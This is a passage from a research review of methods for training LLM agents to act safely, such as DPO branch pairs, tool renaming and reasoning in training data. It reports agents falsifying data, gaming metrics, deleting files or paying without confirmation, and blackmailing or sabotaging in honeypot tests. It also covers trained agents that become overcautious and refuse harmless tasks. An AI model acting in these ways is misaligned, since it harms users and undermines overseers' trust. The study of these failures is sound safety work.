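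Each model was tested on two versions of eight new scenarios, with three runs per version, for a total of 48 runs. The untrained model committed severe violations in three runs (6.25%), the DPO-trained model in six (12.5%), and a model given supervised fine-tuning on the safe steps in nine (18.75%). The DPO-trained model never reached its performance target, honestly or otherwise, while the untrained model reached it in 12.5% of runs.

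The kind of violation also changed. All three of the untrained model's violations involved falsified data, whereas three of the trained model's six involved gaming the metric and three fell under "other". We would expect this if training had moved probability from one unsafe action to another, as with the two delete commands in the disk-space example. But the same shift towards gaming the metric appeared when Uyar left the model untrained and only added safety instructions to its prompt, so it may have little to do with DPO.

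The numbers are too small to show that the training did harm. With three runs per scenario version, the untrained model's three violations could all come from a single scenario. Uyar treats the experiment as a lesson about data, because a weak agent rarely carries a violation through several steps and so provides little material for pairs, though it still sometimes misbehaves in the test. The experiment provides little evidence about how branch pairs perform when they are plentiful and varied.

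### DPO on separate runs of the same task

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) used far more data but no shared prefixes. Plaut trained four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the tools' responses. In one task, similar to the disk-space example, the user's disk is almost full and the agent has to free as much space as possible by deleting files. In another, the user asks for a larger dose of a patient's diabetes medicine without saying how large.

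Most of these requests are legitimate, so refusing them would not help the user. The danger is that the agent will act on a guess. The untrained models usually acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. In the medicine task, for example, Qwen 2.5 7B made up a new dose and entered it in the patient's record.

To build the pairs, Plaut had 27 models attempt every task. Two of these models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini, also scored every run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Two runs of the same task became a pair if their safety scores differed by at least two points. The runs often came from different models, so they could differ in style and planning as well as in safety. Half of the tasks supplied the training pairs, and the other half were used for testing. The evaluator whose scores had selected a model's training data never scored that model in testing, which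 reduces the risk that the model had only learned one evaluator's scoring patterns.

The table gives averages over the four models and both evaluators on the test tasks.

| Training | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Safety pairs, β = 0.1 | 2.18 | 1.69 |
| Safety pairs, β = 0.05 | 2.39 | 1.48 |
| Pairs ranked on both scores, β = 0.05 | 2.13 | 1.67 |

Safety improved greatly on tasks the models had not trained on, but helpfulness fell. Across all the training set-ups, including some that aimed only at helpfulness, the more one score rose, the more the other tended to fall (R² = 0.77). Training on runs ranked for both qualities did not avoid the trade-off, though that dataset was much smaller.

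This pattern suggests that the models became more cautious in general. A model that recognised danger precisely could have checked the facts and then acted, which usually earns full marks for both safety and helpfulness. The training data included runs from models that scored well on both, but none of the trained models learned to combine them. A total refusal usually gets full marks for safety and none for helpfulness, so an overly cautious model looks very safe on this benchmark.

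Some of the caution was well targeted. After safety training, Qwen 2.5 7B responded to the medicine request by asking for the new dose, which was the missing information. The response scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness. In the disk-space example, the equivalent would be to ask whether `old_backup` is the only copy. But every ToolEmu task has some risk built in, so the scores don't measure whether the trained models would also ask needless questions when nothing was at stake. The test tasks were new to the models but may have used tools from training, because Plaut did not keep the tools in the two halves separate.

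The safety gain was fairly durable. After a second round of DPO on helpfulness alone, the models kept on average 84% of it, measured against models trained only on helpfulness. Plaut cautions that the helpfulness training may have been ineffective.

These results differ from those in SafeBranch, where DPO on separate runs had almost no effect, probably in part because of the amount of data. Plaut had several thousand safety pairs per training run and required the two scores in each pair to differ widely, whereas Lee and colleagues sized their comparison set to match a dataset of 475 pairs. With enough pairs, incidental differences between runs are more likely to cancel out.

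The two benchmarks also reward different behaviour. In ToolEmu, an agent can usually earn a high safety score by stopping to ask, which works for almost any risk. To succeed safely in IS-Bench, it has to finish the job and take a particular precaution at the right moment, such as turning off the fan before wiping it. Separate runs may be enough to teach an agent to hold back, but branch pairs seem to have a larger advantage when the agent must learn which precaution to take and when.

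## Whether the lesson carries over to new tool names and new tools

The altered tasks in SafeBranch changed the objects around the robot but not the actions it could take. Software agents often face the opposite change, when a company connects them to new tools and they have to work out from the tools' names and descriptions which ones can do damage. Two studies from 2026 test whether what an agent has learned carries over after such a change. One measures safety, but most of its results come from supervised fine-tuning. The other trains on preference pairs but measures only task success.

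### An office assistant in an online shop

In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) trained small models to ask the user before doing anything irreversible. They built a simulated world in which every tool is declared to compute something, read data, write data or do something destructive. "Destructive" covers anything the agent can't take back, including sending an email or paying for an order. A program replays each run and checks that the user confirmed a proposal before every destructive call, so no human or model has to judge the runs.

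The training tasks use 18 office tools for contacts, a calendar, a mailbox and a to-do list. The test uses 17 tools from an online shop, which share no names, arguments or object types with the office tools. The system prompt gives the same rules in both settings, including one to confirm before any irreversible action. In the shop, the agent therefore only has to recognize that this rule covers placing an order or requesting a refund.

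The main model was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that are trained while the original model stays frozen. SFT used about 6,000 correct office runs and 15,000 public examples of tool use. In the office, the untrained model made 94 unconfirmed destructive calls in 498 tasks, and the trained model made almost none. In the shop, training raised the number from 7 to 24 in 547 tasks. Three other small models showed the same pattern, with unconfirmed calls rising from 1, 2 and 2 to 45, 6 and 39.

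Purchases were the worst case. The untrained model handled 75% of them correctly and the SFT model only 32%, mostly because it paid without asking. The trained agents also often changed a delivery address without first reading the order, although another rule in the prompt required it. Their efficiency did carry over. The SFT model completed more shopping tasks than the untrained one and wrote about a third as much text.

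Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the habit of asking had become attached to the names of the office tools. That is plausible, but the shop differs from the office in much more than tool names, so the test can't isolate the effect of the names. Evidence from two other versions of the training data suggests that what the model learned about when to call a tool also mattered. These versions kept the same office tools but added examples in which the agent should decline a request because no suitable tool was available. Unconfirmed calls in the shop rose to 42 with one version and 64 with the other.

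### Telling the model what its tools do

In these experiments, the model saw each tool's name, description and parameters but not its declared effect. Kovalenko and Redchych therefore trained another version, adding to every description the tool's effect and whether repeating the call would change anything. In a third of the office runs, they also replaced the tool names with one of two sets of synonyms to make it harder for the model to tie the habit to particular names.

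Unconfirmed calls in the shop fell from 24 to 19, reversing 5 of the 17 additional calls that SFT had caused. The difference in violations per task was not statistically significant. The share of purchases that followed a confirmation rose more clearly, from 32% to 50%, but that is only an increase from 9 to 14 of 28 tasks. The experiment also can't separate the effects of the annotations and the new names, because both changed at once.

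Annotations may still be useful despite the small gain. Two thirds of the runs kept the original tool names, and if a model can already tell from the name when to ask, training does little to teach it to use a "destructive" label. Kovalenko and Redchych suggest renaming every tool in every run, or adding a third set of tools to the training data.

### What DPO added

The preference results come from a second stage of training, in which the team trained the SFT model for another 300 steps on 7,580 branch pairs. The two branches of each pair share a conversation and differ only in a single final turn, which is correct in one and faulty in the other. At most 400 pairs contrast asking for confirmation with going ahead. Most of the others concern errors of competence, such as picking the wrong tool or reading the same data twice.

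Half of the training in this stage was ordinary SFT. A control model got 300 more steps of SFT and no preference pairs, which makes it a fair comparison for the DPO model.

| Model | Unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop | Shopping tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7 | 74.4% |
| SFT | 24 | 82.6% |
| SFT with annotations and some renaming | 19 | 83.9% |
| SFT, then more SFT (control) | 24 | 83.7% |
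| SFT, then DPO | 5 | 67.1% |

DPO cut the number of unconfirmed calls from 24 to 5, although none of the office pairs involved a shopping tool. If this result is reliable, the model learned something from the pairs that doesn't depend on the names of the office tools. But the DPO model also completed fewer tasks than the untrained one, and the published results don't include how many purchases it attempted, so the drop could have come from attempting fewer purchases rather than from asking for confirmation more often.

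A general reluctance to use tools is probably not the explanation. On 240 requests from a standard function-calling test where none of the offered tools fit, the DPO model correctly declined to call a tool on 165 and the control on 186, so DPO made the model more likely to call a tool on these requests.

The count of 5 also comes from a single training run, and such counts can vary a lot. With NPO, a related method that only makes the faulty turn less likely, the model from one run made 16 unconfirmed calls and the model from a second run with a different random seed made 53.

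Kovalenko and Redchych found that training on pairs never beat the control on their held-out tasks, possibly in part because of how the rejected turns were made. Scripts produced most of them by corrupting a correct turn, and SFT had already made such turns very unlikely. The team found that an early SFT model gave each faulty token, on average, about a thousandth of the probability that the original model gave it. The squeezing effect is strongest for outputs this unlikely.

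The first attempt at this stage failed. Among other errors, the loss penalised the faulty turn through to its closing tag, which the correct turn also needs. Models trained with DPO and NPO then left between 29% and 68% of their tool calls unclosed on held-out tasks. The problem did not show in the training curves.

### Separating the decision from its wording

*Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) takes its rejected actions from the model being trained. At each step of an expert's trajectory, the method uses the expert's action as the chosen one. It then samples four actions from the model at the same point, discards any that are invalid or equivalent to the expert's, and keeps the most probable of the rest as the rejected action. The two actions share the same history, and the agent executes neither, so there is no machine to restore.

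A "rejected" action here is one that differs from the expert's, so it may be a harmless mistake or a reasonable alternative. The method is meant to raise task success, and none of its tests measure safety.

The analysis behind it applies to safety training all the same. An action has two aspects: what the agent decides to do, and how it writes that decision down. Write $u$ for the decision and $\phi$ for the format, which includes the names of the tools. Chen and Yuille split the log-probability of an action in situation $s$ into two parts:

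$$\log \pi_\theta = G(u \mid s) + H(\phi \mid s, u)$$

$G$ scores the decision and $H$ scores its written form. They also allow for a remainder that is the same for every decision and format. The remainder cancels when DPO compares the chosen decision $u^+$ with the rejected decision $u^-$, which leaves the margin

$$\left[G(u^+ \mid s) - G(u^- \mid s)\right] + \left[H(\phi \mid s, u^+) - H(\phi \mid s, u^-)\right]$$

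In the disk-space example, $u^+$ is the decision to list the folder and $u^-$ is the decision to delete it. The first bracket measures how strongly the model favors listing over deleting. The second measures how strongly it favors the text of the listing command over the text `rm -rf`. The loss depends only on their sum, so training can lower the loss just by making the model less likely to produce the text `rm -rf`.

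Their remedy is to present the same pair in several formats. Suppose the deletion tool has ten names across the training data. What the model learns about the decision helps with every pair, while what it learns about one name helps with only a tenth of them. If the formats are balanced, the second bracket's contributions to the gradient should roughly average out, so that training mainly affects the decision.

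This model is simplified, because a real network has no separate stores for decisions and wording. The training data also determines what counts as a decision. Any preference that holds in every training format ends up in $G$, whether it is about the danger of losing data or about deletion in general.

Chen and Yuille used four formats, combining two ways of writing a tool call with either the original or the new tool names. When a tool is renamed, its name changes in the tool list and in both actions, so the model doesn't see the old name in that example. For example, `find_user_id_by_name_zip` becomes `lookup_customer_by_name_zip`. But each tool has only one alternative name, so the model could simply learn both names.

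In some examples, they also alter the history by inserting a wrong tool call and its error message before the expert's action, without changing the right decision.

### How much the rewriting helped

Chen and Yuille tested each part of the method on StableToolBench, a benchmark of tool use. The benchmark's perturbed version changes the prompt but not the right decision, for instance by renaming tools, reordering arguments, adding irrelevant tools or cutting descriptions. These are the accuracies for Qwen3.5-2B, averaged over three training runs.

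| Training | Standard prompts | Perturbed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.1% | 52.3% |
| SFT with rewriting | 83.4% | 81.1% |
| Agentic-DPO without any rewriting | 88.0% | 76.6% |
| Agentic-DPO without new formats and names | 88.5% | 75.3% |
| Agentic-DPO without altered histories | 89.2% | 78.5% |
| Agentic-DPO without the SFT anchor | 72.5% | 68.2% |
| Full Agentic-DPO | 90.9% | 85.5% |

When the prompt changed, the model lost 11.4 points of accuracy without rewriting and 5.4 points with it. Rewriting raised accuracy on standard prompts by only 2.9 points, so a developer who tested only on those would miss most of the benefit. The pattern was similar for the larger Gemma3-4B model, where rewriting raised accuracy from 64.0% to 72.8% on changed prompts and from 74.4% to 76.5% on standard ones.

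Using only one kind of rewriting made little difference to the Qwen model's perturbed accuracy, which was 76.6% with neither kind, 75.3% with only the altered histories, and 78.5% with only the new formats and names. Chen and Yuille did not test renaming by itself, so its contribution is unclear.

Plain SFT lost only 4.8 points on perturbed prompts, less than Agentic-DPO without rewriting, but the SFT model was much less accurate to begin with. On Gemma3-4B, SFT lost more than Agentic-DPO without rewriting (15.3 points versus 10.4), so these results don't show that preference training depends more on wording than SFT does.

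The SFT anchor on the expert's action was essential. Initial SFT on the rewritten data gave 83.4% accuracy on standard prompts, but preference training without the anchor lowered it to 72.5%, a drop consistent with likelihood displacement. When Chen and Yuille skipped the initial SFT, accuracy was zero because the model no longer wrote valid tool calls.

The anchor also makes it harder to tell how much the model learned from the pairs themselves. Chen and Yuille put the anchor's gradient at about ten times that of the preference term at the start of preference training. The full method therefore gives the model several more rounds of imitation as well as the comparison with its own mistakes. A control with the same amount of extra SFT, like the one Kovalenko and Redchych used, would separate the two effects.

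To test whether the model had only learned the particular rewrites, Chen and Yuille divided the perturbations into two that resemble the training formats and seven that don't. The full method scored 89.6% on the first group and 86.9% on the second. It scored 86.6% on one of the seven, which replaces tool names with aliases from the tool's domain. Using aliases is still a kind of renaming, so it isn't very far from the training data. The benchmark also has a harder version with meaningless names such as `tool_17`, but the reported averages exclude it.

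The reported scores on perturbed prompts are not all consistent. SFT with rewriting scores 81.1% in the main results but averages only 61% across the nine individual perturbations. Full Agentic-DPO scores 85.5% and 87.5%, respectively. Adding preference training to SFT with rewriting therefore improves performance on perturbed prompts by about 4 points or about 26, depending on which results are used.

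Another test changed the tools themselves as well as their names. Chen and Yuille trained a 9-billion-parameter model on one public collection of tool calls and tested it on a separate benchmark. On requests contributed by real users, SFT lowered accuracy from 56.1% to 51.5%, while Agentic-DPO raised it slightly, to 57.2%. Here SFT damaged the ability to choose the right call, rather than the habit of asking for confirmation as it had in the shop. Training that included preference pairs avoided this loss of accuracy.

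Together, the two studies suggest that agents can easily tie a lesson to tool names. Varying the names helps to prevent this, at least for lessons about competence. Labeling each tool with its effect ought to help for the same reason, since the label stays the same when the name changes, but the measured gain so far is small.

### Synonyms, random names and misleading names

Developers were renaming tools in training data before these studies. *Hammer* (2024) replaced function names with random strings to make a model read the descriptions. *TxAgent* (2025), a medical agent, trained on 20 rewritten versions of each tool's name, description and arguments.

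Random names and synonyms prepare an agent for tools it hasn't seen, but possibly not for tools with misleading names, which are a bigger safety concern. For example, a deletion tool named `reclaim_path` sounds harmless, and the agent can tell what it does only from its description.

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to look up places and ticket prices with 12 tools. In the test, one tool kept its name, but its description now ruled out the old use, and a new tool did that job instead. The rate of forbidden calls to the ticket-price tool rose from 1.6% before training to 24.2% after 400 steps of SFT. After 800 steps, accuracy on this test was 50.4 points lower than on ordinary tasks. Rewriting tool names and documentation during training reduced the gap to 14.9 points. A model trained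 by reinforcement learning also did better than the SFT model, and Lv and colleagues attribute this to the penalty it received for wrong calls.

In *Deneb-Vritra*, Khan, P and Shaik (2026) found that the type of renaming matters a great deal. They studied Laya, a small model that picks one of several options, each with a name and a description. This resembles choosing a tool from a list, though Laya isn't an agent. They moved each name to another option's description so that the two conflicted, then counted how often the model followed the name.

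An ordinary fine-tuned version followed the tool's name rather than its description in 58.8% of cases. Adding training examples with neutral names, such as letters and numbers, only reduced this to 51.6%. Adding examples with the names moved to the wrong descriptions reduced it to 6.8%. Neutral names never conflict with the description, so a model doesn't learn from them which one to rely on. Swapped names work more like reversed pairs, because they put the familiar name on the wrong option.

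Training with randomised names gave the description more influence but did not remove the influence of the name. When Khan and colleagues blocked the connections through which the trained models read the descriptions, the models went back to following the name in 56% to 58% of cases. If agents behave the same way, one that has learned to read descriptions could fall back on names when a description is vague or missing.

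For branch pairs, this suggests swapping names between safe and unsafe tools, as well as inventing new names. In some pairs, the tool that deletes the folder would be named `list_files`, and the tool that lists its contents would be named `delete_folder`. The agent would have to read both descriptions to find the safe action. Nobody seems to have tried this with safety pairs.

Many agents, however, have few tool names to change. They type commands such as `rm -rf` into a single shell tool, and they know what these commands do from their original training, not from a description in the prompt. A developer could rename the commands inside a sandbox and document the new names there, but a real machine would still use the old ones.

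### The same harm under a different name

Renaming a tool without changing what it does tests whether the agent's behaviour depends on the name. *AgentLTL* (2026) runs this test by giving generic tools new names from fields such as finance and healthcare and rewriting the rules to match. An agent that passes may have learned to recognise danger, or it may equally have learned to avoid deletion, whatever the tool is called.

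Renaming could even encourage the second outcome. If every training pair were dangerous, a reluctance to delete under any name would work the same way in the earlier small model as general timidity. Increasing the number of tool names used in training from one to nine would then lower the agent's use of a newly named deletion tool from 38% to 17% in dangerous situations, but also from 70% to 58% in harmless ones, such as clearing a cache folder.

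Effect annotations have a similar limitation. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a developer mark a tool as read-only or destructive. The mark belongs to the tool, so it is the same whether `old_backup` holds files that a program can rebuild or the only copy of someone's photographs. An agent that always asks before using a destructive tool would protect the photographs, but it would also ask before deleting every cache folder.

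Kovalenko and Redchych included one case where the right behaviour changes but the tool doesn't. The user asks the agent to cancel a meeting and adds that there is no need to ask first. The untrained model succeeded in 32% of these tasks, the SFT model in 100% and the DPO model in 98%. So on a familiar tool, the trained models almost always skipped the confirmation when the user said it wasn't needed. In the disk-space example, the user hasn't said this, and the agent would have to judge from the folder itself whether deleting it is safe.

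## What changes when the pair contains a reason for the safe action

Agents often write a sentence or two of reasoning before they act, and branch pairs can include that text. On the safe branch of the disk-space example, the agent might write that it sees no sign of a second copy of `old_backup`, and then list the folder. Training on this pair changes what the agent writes about the risk as well as which command it runs. That could help with unfamiliar commands, since losing the only copy is equally bad whether the agent deletes it with `rm` or `find`. But the agent could also learn to write the sentence as a stock phrase and delete the folder anyway.

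### Where the two branches now part

Lee and colleagues print the text of the fan pair from SafeBranch. On the rejected side, the agent writes that the towel is wet, the fan is dusty and wiping will remove the dust, as the goal requires, and then it wipes the fan. On the chosen side, it writes that turning off the fan before wiping it with a wet towel is "necessary for safety", to avoid electrical hazards, and then it switches the fan off.

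The first tokens that differ are therefore the opening words of the two explanations, "Turning" and "The", and everything after them has a term in the loss. Write $z$ for the reasoning, $a$ for the action and $p$ for the prompt and shared prefix. The log-probability of an answer is that of its reasoning plus that of its action given the reasoning, so the quantity $m$ in the DPO loss splits into two parts:

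$$m = \beta\left[\Delta \log \pi(z_c \mid p) - \Delta \log \pi(z_r \mid p)\right] + \beta\left[\Delta \log \pi(a_c \mid p, z_c) - \Delta \log \pi(a_r \mid p, z_r)\right]$$

As before, Δ is the change since the start of training. The first bracket grows when the agent becomes more likely to write about the electrical hazard, or less likely to write only about the dust. The second bracket grows when the agent becomes more likely to switch the fan off after the safety sentence, or less likely to wipe it after the dust sentence.

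Most of the gradient probably comes from the first bracket, which covers the reasoning. Once the agent has written that it must turn off the fan, the command to do so is almost certain, as is the wipe command after a sentence about wiping, so these commands add little to the gradient. The reasoning is also longer than the action, at 21 words on the chosen side and 26 on the rejected side.

Training an agent to mention a risk more often can be enough to make it safer. Suppose an agent mentions possible data loss in 10% of dangerous situations. It asks the user first 90% of the time after mentioning the risk and 5% of the time otherwise, so it asks in about 14% of dangerous situations overall. If training raises the rate of mentioning the risk to 90% and changes nothing else, the agent asks in about 82%, and the gain should extend to any command for which it writes the same warning. But if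 the warning doesn't influence the action, the agent asks 5% of the time both before and after training. The training loss falls by the same amount in both cases.

The wording of the fan pair isn't ideal for teaching a reason. The chosen sentence opens with the action, so the agent announces that it will turn the fan off before it mentions the hazard. The sentence also never says that the fan is running, which is what makes the precaution necessary. Lee and colleagues delete the critic's hint from the prompt, but the chosen answer follows the hint so closely that much of it remains. A sentence that started with the running fan and the wet towel would tie the precaution more closely to the situation.

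The published prompt specifies that the agent give its action before its reasoning, but the reasoning comes first in the published pair. If the trained agent followed the prompt's order during testing, its reasoning came too late to affect the action.

### Editing the reasoning and watching the action

A stated reason can help the agent apply a lesson to new situations only if the agent writes the reason when there is danger and not otherwise, and if its action depends on that reason. A safe version of the same situation can test the first condition. For example, if the folder holds only cache files, the agent should no longer give the warning about a second copy.

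To test the second, a developer can stop the agent after its reasoning, change the text and let it choose an action. In the disk-space example, the warning might be replaced with a remark that the folder is safe to remove. If the agent now deletes the folder, the reasoning influences its decision. If it still lists the contents, the decision comes from something else, which could be a habit of avoiding `rm -rf` or recognition of the danger directly from the prefix. This test alone can't distinguish between those two explanations.

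Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, ran a test of this kind on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model. The model had to navigate a small text map, collect a key and open a door. When they gave it the beginning of its reasoning from a different decision and made it choose an action, its choice followed the transplanted text. Editing the model's internal activations during the reasoning had much less effect. The task did not involve safety, but the result shows that reasoning text can steer an agent's actions.

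They also found that the model settles on an action well before it states its choice. They interrupted the reasoning at many points in 1,276 decisions and checked which action the model preferred. The preference typically settled about halfway through. In the 753 decisions where the model explicitly stated its choice, the preference had almost always settled before the statement, by a median of 523 tokens. A developer who edited only the final statement might therefore see no effect and wrongly conclude that the reasoning didn't influence the action.

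Editing has another weakness, because a sentence the model would never have written may produce odd behaviour. *Thought Branches* (2025) instead resamples the reasoning of a model that is given the chance to blackmail someone in a test scenario. For each sentence, the model generates 100 alternative continuations, and a judge model decides which end in blackmail. The same procedure would work for deletion. If the agent deletes the folder far more often when it happens not to write the warning, the warning probably matters.

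A developer can also build pairs that directly train the link between reason and action. Both branches would contain the same warning, that there is no evidence of a second copy, and would differ only in the command that follows. The first bracket in the formula is then zero, so the loss can fall only if, after the warning, the agent becomes more likely to list the folder than to delete it.

*SAFER* (2025) comes close to this with preference data for chat models. It ranks correct safety reasoning first, reasoning that starts wrong and then corrects itself second, and reasoning that stays wrong last. The second and third kinds begin with the same mistaken text, so pairing them gives a branch pair that splits partway through the reasoning. In the disk-space example, the agent might start both branches by saying that an untouched folder is probably junk, but only in the chosen branch would it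 go on to consider that the folder may be the only copy.

### When the hint stays in the training prompt

To check whether deleting the critic's hint matters, Lee and colleagues trained a second set of agents with the hint left in the prompt. The data were otherwise identical, and no agent received hints during testing. Before training, the agent had a safe success rate of 0.031 and a safety recall of 0.273.

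| Training | Safe success, hint removed | Safe success, hint kept | Recall, hint removed | Recall, hint kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.219 | 0.000 | 0.422 | 0.270 |
| DPO only | 0.250 | 0.133 | 0.488 | 0.409 |
| SFT, then DPO | 0.281 | 0.138 | 0.467 | 0.425 |

When the prompt included the hint, the agent learned nothing measurable about safety from SFT. The hint names the right action, so the model can predict the safe answer without using information about whether the fan is running.

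Adding a term for the hint to the two-parameter model from earlier can illustrate this. The hint is present in training and absent in the test. Suppose training again lowers the log-odds of the unsafe command by 4, which brings its probability in dangerous situations down to 14%. If the hint is as noticeable as the signs of danger, it accounts for a third of the change, and the agent runs the command 39% of the time once the hint is gone. If the hint is twice as noticeable as the signs of danger, the agent runs the command 70% of the time without it.

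DPO's results may have worsened less than SFT's because DPO also lowers the probability of the unsafe answer. When the hint already makes the safe answer likely, the model has little left to learn from SFT, but with DPO it can still learn from the rejected answer.

For the full method, the halving of safe success could easily have arisen by chance. The rate of 0.281 is nine tasks out of 32, and 0.138 fits four out of 29, presumably because some runs did not finish. Recall differs by only four points, and both versions are far above the untrained agent, so the agent trained with hints did learn something that worked without them. The SFT comparison, at seven tasks against none, is more convincing.

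The fan task shows what dependence on a cue looks like. An agent trained with hints once again tried to wipe the running fan. In reasoning that Lee and colleagues print from the same task, the agent cited "Step Guidance" to turn the fan off first, though its input contained no such guidance. The paper shows the action and the reasoning separately, so they may not come from the same answer. If they do, the agent stated the right precaution and then ignored it. The agent trained without hints wrote that the fan was powered and the towel was wet, and switched the fan off.

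An agent can learn to repeat a justification without learning when it applies. Ordinary training data can create a similar problem. If the system prompt in every training run reminds the agent to check before deleting, the agent may be careful only when that reminder is present.

### MOSAIC's separate safety check

*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (ICML 2026) introduces MOSAIC, a method that gives safety reasoning a separate place in the agent's output. The agent first writes a plan. It can then use a marked block to check the plan for risks such as irreversible effects, permission changes and suspicious tool outputs. Next, it calls a tool, gives a final answer, or calls a refusal tool that ends the run with a justification. The agent learns when to use the optional check.

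MOSAIC uses reinforcement learning instead of branch pairs and DPO. The agent attempts each training task four times, and GPT-4o compares the attempts two at a time, choosing the safer and more appropriate one or declaring a tie. A win earns one point and a tie half a point. The reward also includes up to two points for correct formatting, minus a penalty for turns longer than 400 tokens. Training then makes attempts that score above the average of the four more likely.

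The judge reads the reasoning as well as the actions, which lets it penalise a dangerous step in a run that ends well. But it could also favour a run because the agent sounds careful, and that would encourage stock phrases.

The table shows four open-weight models before and after training. The first two columns come from AgentHarm, and the last comes from ordinary tasks in another benchmark, Agent Security Bench.

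| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% | 90% → 84% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% | 44% → 85% |
| Phi-4 | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% | 78% → 91% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 98% → 98% | 34% → 39% | 84% → 79% |

Qwen2.5-7B improved most on safety. Its harm score, which measures how far it gets with harmful tasks, fell from 0.18 to 0.09. Phi-4 had been refusing too much, and training made it more useful but somewhat less safe. Each of these results comes from a single training run, and results vary a lot between runs. In six repeats with Qwen2.5-7B, the refusal rate on harmful tasks ranged from 75% to 94%. That model's drop in completed tasks was probably due to chance, since it completed 92% on average across the repeats.

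Some of the learning carried over to privacy leaks, a risk the training tasks did not cover. On a privacy benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B leaked sensitive information in 26% of runs instead of 32%, and its answers became slightly more helpful. Phi-4 also leaked less, but mostly because it helped less.

To test the check's effect, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B without it, leaving any safety reasoning to the plan. This model refused only 59% of harmful tasks, compared with 87% for the full method and 74% before training. It also refused fewer harmless tasks than the full method did (7% versus 15%). When attackers hid instructions in tool outputs, the attacks succeeded less often against the model without the check (24% versus 33%), even though it refused less often. The check seems mainly to make the agent more likely to refuse.

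That doesn't show that the content of the check determines the action. After training, Qwen2.5-7B used the block on 72% of its turns and Phi-4 on 30.5%. Qwen3-4B-Thinking used it on only 0.1% but still refused 89% of harmful tasks, because it does its safety reasoning in its ordinary thinking instead. The paper acknowledges that an action need not follow from the check before it. Swapping the block's contents while keeping the plan unchanged would test this more directly than removing the block from training.

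The prompt and the refusal tool have a large effect even without training. GPT-4o and GPT-5, two older models, refused no harmful tasks as plain tool-calling agents. With the prompt and the tool, they refused over 90% of harmful tasks, but they also began to refuse harmless ones (19% for GPT-4o and 24% for GPT-5).

### Training on reasons and on actions alone

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares reasons with actions more directly. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 on honeypots, scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, in this case by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The model did so in 22% of cases on average.

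They first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it resisted very similar temptations, but misbehaviour fell only to 15%. They then generated new responses with a system prompt that also told the model, for example, to think carefully about its role and respect established rules. They removed these extra instructions before training, much as Lee and colleagues removed the critic's hint. The model discussed the ethics of the situation more often in the new responses, and training on the best set reduced misbehaviour to about 3%. The results were similar when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts.

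The first set of responses also contained some reasons. In one published example, the model declines to sabotage a competitor because that would compromise its integrity. The extra instructions also encouraged openness and deference to people, so the two sets of responses may have differed in attitude as well as in how much they explained. Hidden thinking was turned off, so "reasoning" here means the explanation the user sees.

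In a reversal of the experiment with the critic's hint, Kutasov and colleagues placed an instruction to be ruthless before well-behaved responses during training, which reduced misbehaviour further. The model has more to learn from the situation when it must choose the safe answer despite the prompt than when a helpful hint makes that answer easy to predict.

The best evidence of transfer comes from a dataset in which the model only gives advice. A user faces an ethical dilemma, such as whether to get around an oversight rule, and the model responds thoughtfully. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations reduced misbehaviour about as much as training on 85 million tokens of honeypot transcripts, which brought it down to about 1%. The conversations involved no tool use, so the model can't have learned from them to avoid particular commands. The quality of the explanation mattered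 a great deal, since the misbehaviour rate was 19% when the researchers skipped the last step of preparing the data, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles for the model.

The advice data also gave the best overall result on a broader automated test of misbehaviour, whereas training on the honeypots mostly improved the honeypot scores. But all of this work used SFT, with no rejected answers, and it concerns deliberate misconduct. A model that considers blackmail already has the facts it needs, while the agent in the disk-space example also has to notice that a fact is missing.

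Explanations don't always carry over to actions. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model similar in size to o4-mini on 230,000 synthetic documents about AIs that make good choices, including their reasons for avoiding the alternative. OpenAI trained a second model on documents about bad choices and left this stage out for a third. It then trained all three on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

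The first model did better on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. On tests of agents, which included secret rule-breaking and cheating on impossible coding tasks, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly. Kutasov and colleagues had more success with documents about Claude's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs, which cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. Neither team compared documents that give reasons with otherwise similar documents that don't, so the reasons may not explain the difference. OpenAI's documents describe what other AIs did and why, whereas a branch pair puts the reason right before the agent's own action.

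## Tests that separate recognising risk from avoiding commands

Most safety evaluations measure how often an agent takes an unsafe action. When every task is dangerous, that rate falls whether branch pairs have taught the agent to recognise risk, to avoid particular commands or to be timid in general. To tell these apart, an evaluation needs both harmless and dangerous tasks, and commands that never appeared in the training pairs.

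### A test with four cells

The simplest design independently varies whether the training pairs contained the command and whether the situation is dangerous. In the disk-space example, suppose `rm -rf` appeared in the pairs and `find -delete` did not. The folder holds either cache files or the only copy of someone's data. The table gives the predicted change in how often the agent runs each command after training.

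| Situation | Command | Risk recognition | Command avoidance | General timidity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | `rm -rf` | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Harmless | `rm -rf` | No change | Falls | Falls |
| Dangerous | `find -delete` | Falls | No change | Falls |
| Harmless | `find -delete` | No change | No change | Falls |

An ordinary safety evaluation covers only the first row, where the predictions are all the same.

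The agent should have only one way to delete at a time, because an agent that avoids `rm -rf` may otherwise switch to `find -delete`, which would increase its use of the new command. The harmless tasks also check whether the agent can use each command. If an agent can't clear a cache folder with `find -delete`, its failure to delete `old_backup` that way is not evidence of caution.

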